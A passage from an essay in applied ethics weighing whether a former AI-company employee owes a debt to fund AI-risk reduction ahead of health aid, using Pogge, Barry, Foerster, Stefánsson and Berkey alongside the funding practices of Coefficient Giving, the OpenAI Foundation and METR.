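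By contrast, someone who breaks a neighbour's window usually pays for it and then spends the rest of his money as he likes. If a remedial duty works the same way, Nadia must pay a limited amount before she gives to anything else, and then she should rank causes exactly as Leo does. Suppose she owes $100,000. Spending it on AI risk would save 15 lives on average, and spending the remaining $900,000 on health aid would save 180. The total is 195, five fewer than Leo saves. If she instead used a weight of 10 and had a share of 5%, she would give all her money to AI risk and save 50 fewer lives than Leo.

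The difference between a weight and a debt also matters for people who contributed very little. If Nadia's share is 0.1%, a weight of 10 doesn't change where she should give. But if she owes a debt, she still has to make amends, however small it is, just as a guest who breaks a cheap glass should replace it.

It is hard to say how much a contributor owes. If the debt equals the harm she should expect from her work, she may never be able to pay it. At the example's price of about $6,700 per life, making up for a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of extinction (8,000 expected deaths) would cost about $53 million. Almost any employee would have to give to AI safety for the rest of her life, so treating the duty as a debt would make no practical difference.

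The philosopher Thomas Pogge, who writes about global poverty, argues that what one should give towards reforming unjust institutions and reducing their harms "depends on how much one is contributing to, and benefiting from, their maintenance" (quoted in Anwander 2005). Nadia could start with what she earned from her shares beyond what an ordinary job would have paid. This seems a fair limit for someone who acted in good faith, since paying it leaves her no poorer than if she had never joined. Someone who knowingly helped a reckless company might owe more.

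### Who inherits the debt?

Open Philanthropy has renamed itself Coefficient Giving since it funded OpenAI, but the new name does not remove any obligation that funding created. It has also changed how it raises money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient runs separate funds for causes such as global health and AI safety, and that it has raised more than $300 million for global health and wellbeing from donors other than Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

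A donor who joined the global health fund in 2026 had no part in the 2017 grant to OpenAI. If Coefficient used her gift to make up for that grant, she would be paying for somebody else's decision. Any debt should fall on Moskovitz and Tuna, who funded the grant. If that debt is limited to the $30 million OpenAI received, they have almost certainly spent more than that on AI safety already.

It is harder to say whether staff share their organization's duty. Pogge infers from the claim that rich states harm the poor that their citizens do too, and *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor* (Steinhoff 2012) objects to that inference. Barry agrees that a government's harmful policies do not make every citizen responsible, but he would hold responsible those who supported them. By this standard, someone who joined Open Philanthropy in 2024 to fund vaccines has no duty of her own because of the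 OpenAI grant. She may have to help her employer meet its duty, as an accountant pays a company's bills with the company's money. Holden Karnofsky helped make the decision, so any duty of his own would have continued after he left.

A successor that takes over an organisation's money should also take over its obligations, because otherwise the organisation could escape them by closing. A developer's charitable foundation has even less excuse for avoiding them, since its wealth comes from the company that created the danger. The OpenAI Foundation has initially committed $25 billion to two programmes, one on curing diseases and one on "AI resilience", which includes reducing AI's risks. OpenAI said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion within a year in those areas, in jobs and the economy, and in community programmes. If the foundation has inherited an obligation, it should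 make sure it is spending enough on protection from AI before it spends the rest on medicine.

### Why should the poor lose out?

If Nadia gives her whole $1 million to reducing AI risk instead of health aid, 50 more people die. A mother whose child dies of malaria could ask why her child's chances of survival should depend on where a stranger used to work.

One answer is that other people may have a prior claim on Nadia's money. If she had injured a cyclist and owed him $100,000 for an operation, most people would say she should pay him before giving to charity, even if the charity could do more good with it. But this is less convincing when the difference is 50 lives.

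Treating the duty as a debt reduces the loss to five lives, and Nadia could avoid even that by paying with money she would otherwise have spent on herself. If she sells her holiday home to raise $100,000 for AI safety, she can still give the whole $1 million to health aid. We would also expect a stricter duty to demand a larger personal sacrifice. The mother could reply that the extra $100,000 would save 20 lives if given to health aid and only 15 if given to AI safety, but Nadia would not have given it at all if she hadn't owed it.

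Another complaint is that Nadia is self-regarding, because she cares who is responsible for the harm and the victims do not. Foerster draws a distinction in *Moral Offsetting* that helps here. A person may want to keep her own moral record clean, which Foerster calls an inward-looking motive, or to avoid leaving the world worse than she found it, which is an outward-looking one.

An offer from Leo would show which motive Nadia has. Suppose he plans to give $1 million to health aid, but offers to give it to AI safety if Nadia gives her $1 million to health aid instead. The swap changes nothing for anyone in danger, because each cause still gets $1 million. If Nadia cares mainly about those people, she should be happy to accept. If she refuses because she wants to be the one who gives to AI safety, the complaint is fair.

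### Do rich people also harm the poor?

Leo may be less innocent than he seems. *Confining Pogge's Analysis of Global Poverty to Genuinely Negative Duties* (Daskal 2013) describes Pogge's argument that affluent people harm the poor by supporting, taking part in and benefiting from an unjust global order. On his view, the order is unjust if it foreseeably leaves people without their human rights when a feasible alternative would not. Pogge rejects the defence that poverty has been falling, pointing out that segregation laws harmed Black Americans even though they were much better off than under slavery. He concludes that poverty belongs "at the top, rather than the bottom, of our priority list".

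If Pogge is right, Nadia also has to give extra weight to the lives that health aid saves. The theory of accountability that most favored AI holds that taking part in a harmful system makes a person accountable for all the harm it does. If she applies that theory to poverty too, with a weight of 10, AI is worth 1,500 to her and health aid is worth 2,000, so health aid comes first again.

If people are accountable only for their own share, the parallel makes less difference. Nadia was one of thousands who worked for AI developers, and she is one of hundreds of millions who live comfortably under the world's trade rules. Even if her share of the harm from poverty were 1%, which is probably far too high, her share of the AI danger would need to exceed 5% instead of 3.7%.

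Daskal thinks Pogge exaggerates what negative duties require because he fails to distinguish institutions that create poverty, such as tariffs that stop poor farmers from selling their crops, from those that only fail to prevent it, such as a government that gives little aid. Daskal argues that taking part in the second kind is more like failing to rescue someone than like killing them. Malaria deaths seem to involve both kinds of institution, since mosquitoes spread the disease but poverty keeps many families from protecting themselves.

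The philosopher Judith Lichtenberg notes in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties* that ordinary habits contribute to many other distant harms, for example through climate change and the products we buy. Someone who tried to repair all of them in proportion would have very many harms to address. Nadia's work on AI still stands out if it did much more harm than her shopping.

Leo's failures to help could matter too. Barry thinks that people who culpably ignore a problem may have to sacrifice more when it gets worse. In his example, affluent people could have prevented a famine cheaply but did nothing until others began to die. If Leo understood the danger from AI in 2017 and could easily have helped reduce it, he may owe more today than someone who has just heard of it. He may also owe more to the poor if he has known about malaria for years and given nothing.

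The political philosopher Joshua Cohen would reject most of this accounting. He calls the question of who caused severe poverty a "theological distraction from a moral disgrace" when others could relieve it at little cost. Pogge's answer is mainly practical. He says many decent people ignore appeals to help but are more likely to act if they think they are causing the harm. In an earlier reply to a similar objection from the philosopher Debra Satz, he argued that letting a child in Mali die by declining to spend $80 on sponsorship is less wrong than killing a child for $80. Many people will agree, but the example shows only that causing harm should have some extra weight. If that weight is 1.2, Nadia should choose health aid even if she is responsible for the whole danger from AI.

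### Can good done elsewhere cancel the danger?

A contributor might hope that saving enough lives through health aid would make up for endangering people with AI. *Three kinds of offsetting* (2018) distinguishes some ways of making up for harm. A person who emits greenhouse gases can pay others to emit less, keeping total emissions the same. Someone who pollutes a river can donate to an environmental charity that prevents similar harm elsewhere. A person might also do enough unrelated good to outweigh the harm.

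In the blog post *Carbon offsetting*, Foerster compares offsetting to fixing a car's brakes before driving it. The repair prevents the harm of driving a dangerous car rather than outweighing it. Nadia would come closest to this if she had worked on an unsafe model and persuaded her old company to withdraw it before it hurt anyone.

Foerster uses "moral offsetting" for a different case, in which the harm still happens. For example, Jeff eats meat and gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities to make up for it. Foerster finds that Jeff's meat-eating would still be wrong under several moral theories, but thinks that a good enough act could stop it from making him a worse person overall, provided that he acts at least partly out of concern for others. Askell, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, concludes in *Can we offset immorality?* (2016) that we may at best offset trivial wrongs.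 Helping to impose a risk of extinction would not be a trivial wrong.

Foerster also considers whether only acts beyond the call of duty can offset a wrong. This requirement would pose a problem for Anthropic's founders, who have pledged to give away most of their wealth. Dario Amodei has said that the wealthy have an "obligation" to address inequality, as Fortune (2026) reports. If he is right, the founders would owe part of what they give however they had made their money, and under this requirement that part could not also make up for AI risk.

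Stefánsson argues that even people who can offset should often spend the money on something else. About $6,000 could offset an average American's lifetime emissions, which would add between six months and seven years to other people's lives in total. The same sum could save one or two children from malaria, each of whom would gain about 57 years. The philosopher John Broome thinks the emitter should offset anyway, because otherwise she unjustly harms people. Stefánsson replies that her emissions might cause a storm that injures one person, while her offset prevents a drought from injuring someone else. The offset would then do nothing for her victim and would just be an inefficient way of doing good.

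Some philosophers are more favourable to offsetting. Elson argues that moving climate harms from some people to others need not be unjust, and Byrne (2023), in *Increasing the risk that someone will die*, defends imposing a risk if one reduces risk by the same amount. Nadia may not need these arguments to offset extinction risk, because reducing that risk protects the same people she endangered. Stefánsson's objection is therefore much weaker in that case. It still applies to smaller disasters, where the hospital she protects is unlikely to be the one her model attacks.

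In *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, Berkey thinks doing more good can take priority even when a person could help her own victims. In Berkey's example, Jennifer enjoys aimless drives in a car that emits a mildly carcinogenic gas. Five trips through a wealthy neighbourhood raise each resident's risk of cancer by about 0.01%. She could remove the gas for $1,000, or give the money to a malaria charity. Berkey says she has wronged the residents and probably owes them an apology, but should not spend her limited money on them, because they remain unjustly better off than most people.

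Our judgment about this case may depend more on the numbers than on the residents' wealth. If 100 people live there, removing the gas prevents 0.01 cases of cancer on average, while giving $1,000 to fight malaria saves at least 0.2 lives. Even counting the cancer cases 10 times as heavily would not close that gap. Berkey's other comparison is a better test. If Jennifer instead removed the same amount of gas from a poor neighbourhood with 25 times the cancer rate, he doubts that the wealthy residents could fairly complain. Likewise, an OpenAI engineer with $1,000 to spare should probably not send it to Hugging Face. But extinction would kill the poor as well as the rich, so Berkey's argument gives Nadia much less reason to neglect the risk of extinction.

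If Nadia buys nets because they save many more lives, she may still owe the people she endangered a warning or a public admission.

### Safety research or restraint?

Even if Nadia should put AI risk first, funding safety research may not fulfill her duty. Pogge thinks people who take part in unjust institutions can sometimes compensate the victims, but that reforming the institutions so they stop doing harm matters more. For Nadia, the equivalent of reform would be supporting laws or agreements that restrain developers.

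Giving extra weight to harm one contributes to can also count against research that speeds up AI. Suppose $1 million of safety research would prevent 170 deaths, but would also help a company release a model that attacks a hospital and kills 20 patients who would otherwise have lived. The research would still save 150 lives on balance. But with a weight of 10, the 20 deaths that Nadia's gift helped cause would count as 200. If her share of the original danger is 5%, the research would be worth only about 47 lives to her, far less than health aid. A campaign that saved 150 lives without such side effects would be worth about 218.

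People who made their money at an AI developer may not want to fund such campaigns. Transformer quotes a prediction that donors from the AI industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Karnofsky has defended working on measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. He may be right that companies adopt these measures more readily, but people who hold shares in a developer have a financial reason to believe this.

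The philosopher Leif Wenar, a critic of effective altruism, told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's employees used their wealth to improve their own industry. He reasons that they know it better than anyone, which would be true even if they had done nothing wrong. Such knowledge might also change Nadia's original estimate. If her experience helps her choose better projects than Leo could, her $1 million might save 210 lives by making AI safer. She should then put AI first even if she gives her past no extra weight.

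A former AI company employee who wants to help a group that evaluates AI models may find her knowledge more welcome than her money. METR told Transformer that it takes no donations from AI companies or their executives, and that it has turned down other gifts to protect its impartiality. She could instead explain to such a group's evaluators how her old company tests its models and which results it tends to leave out.
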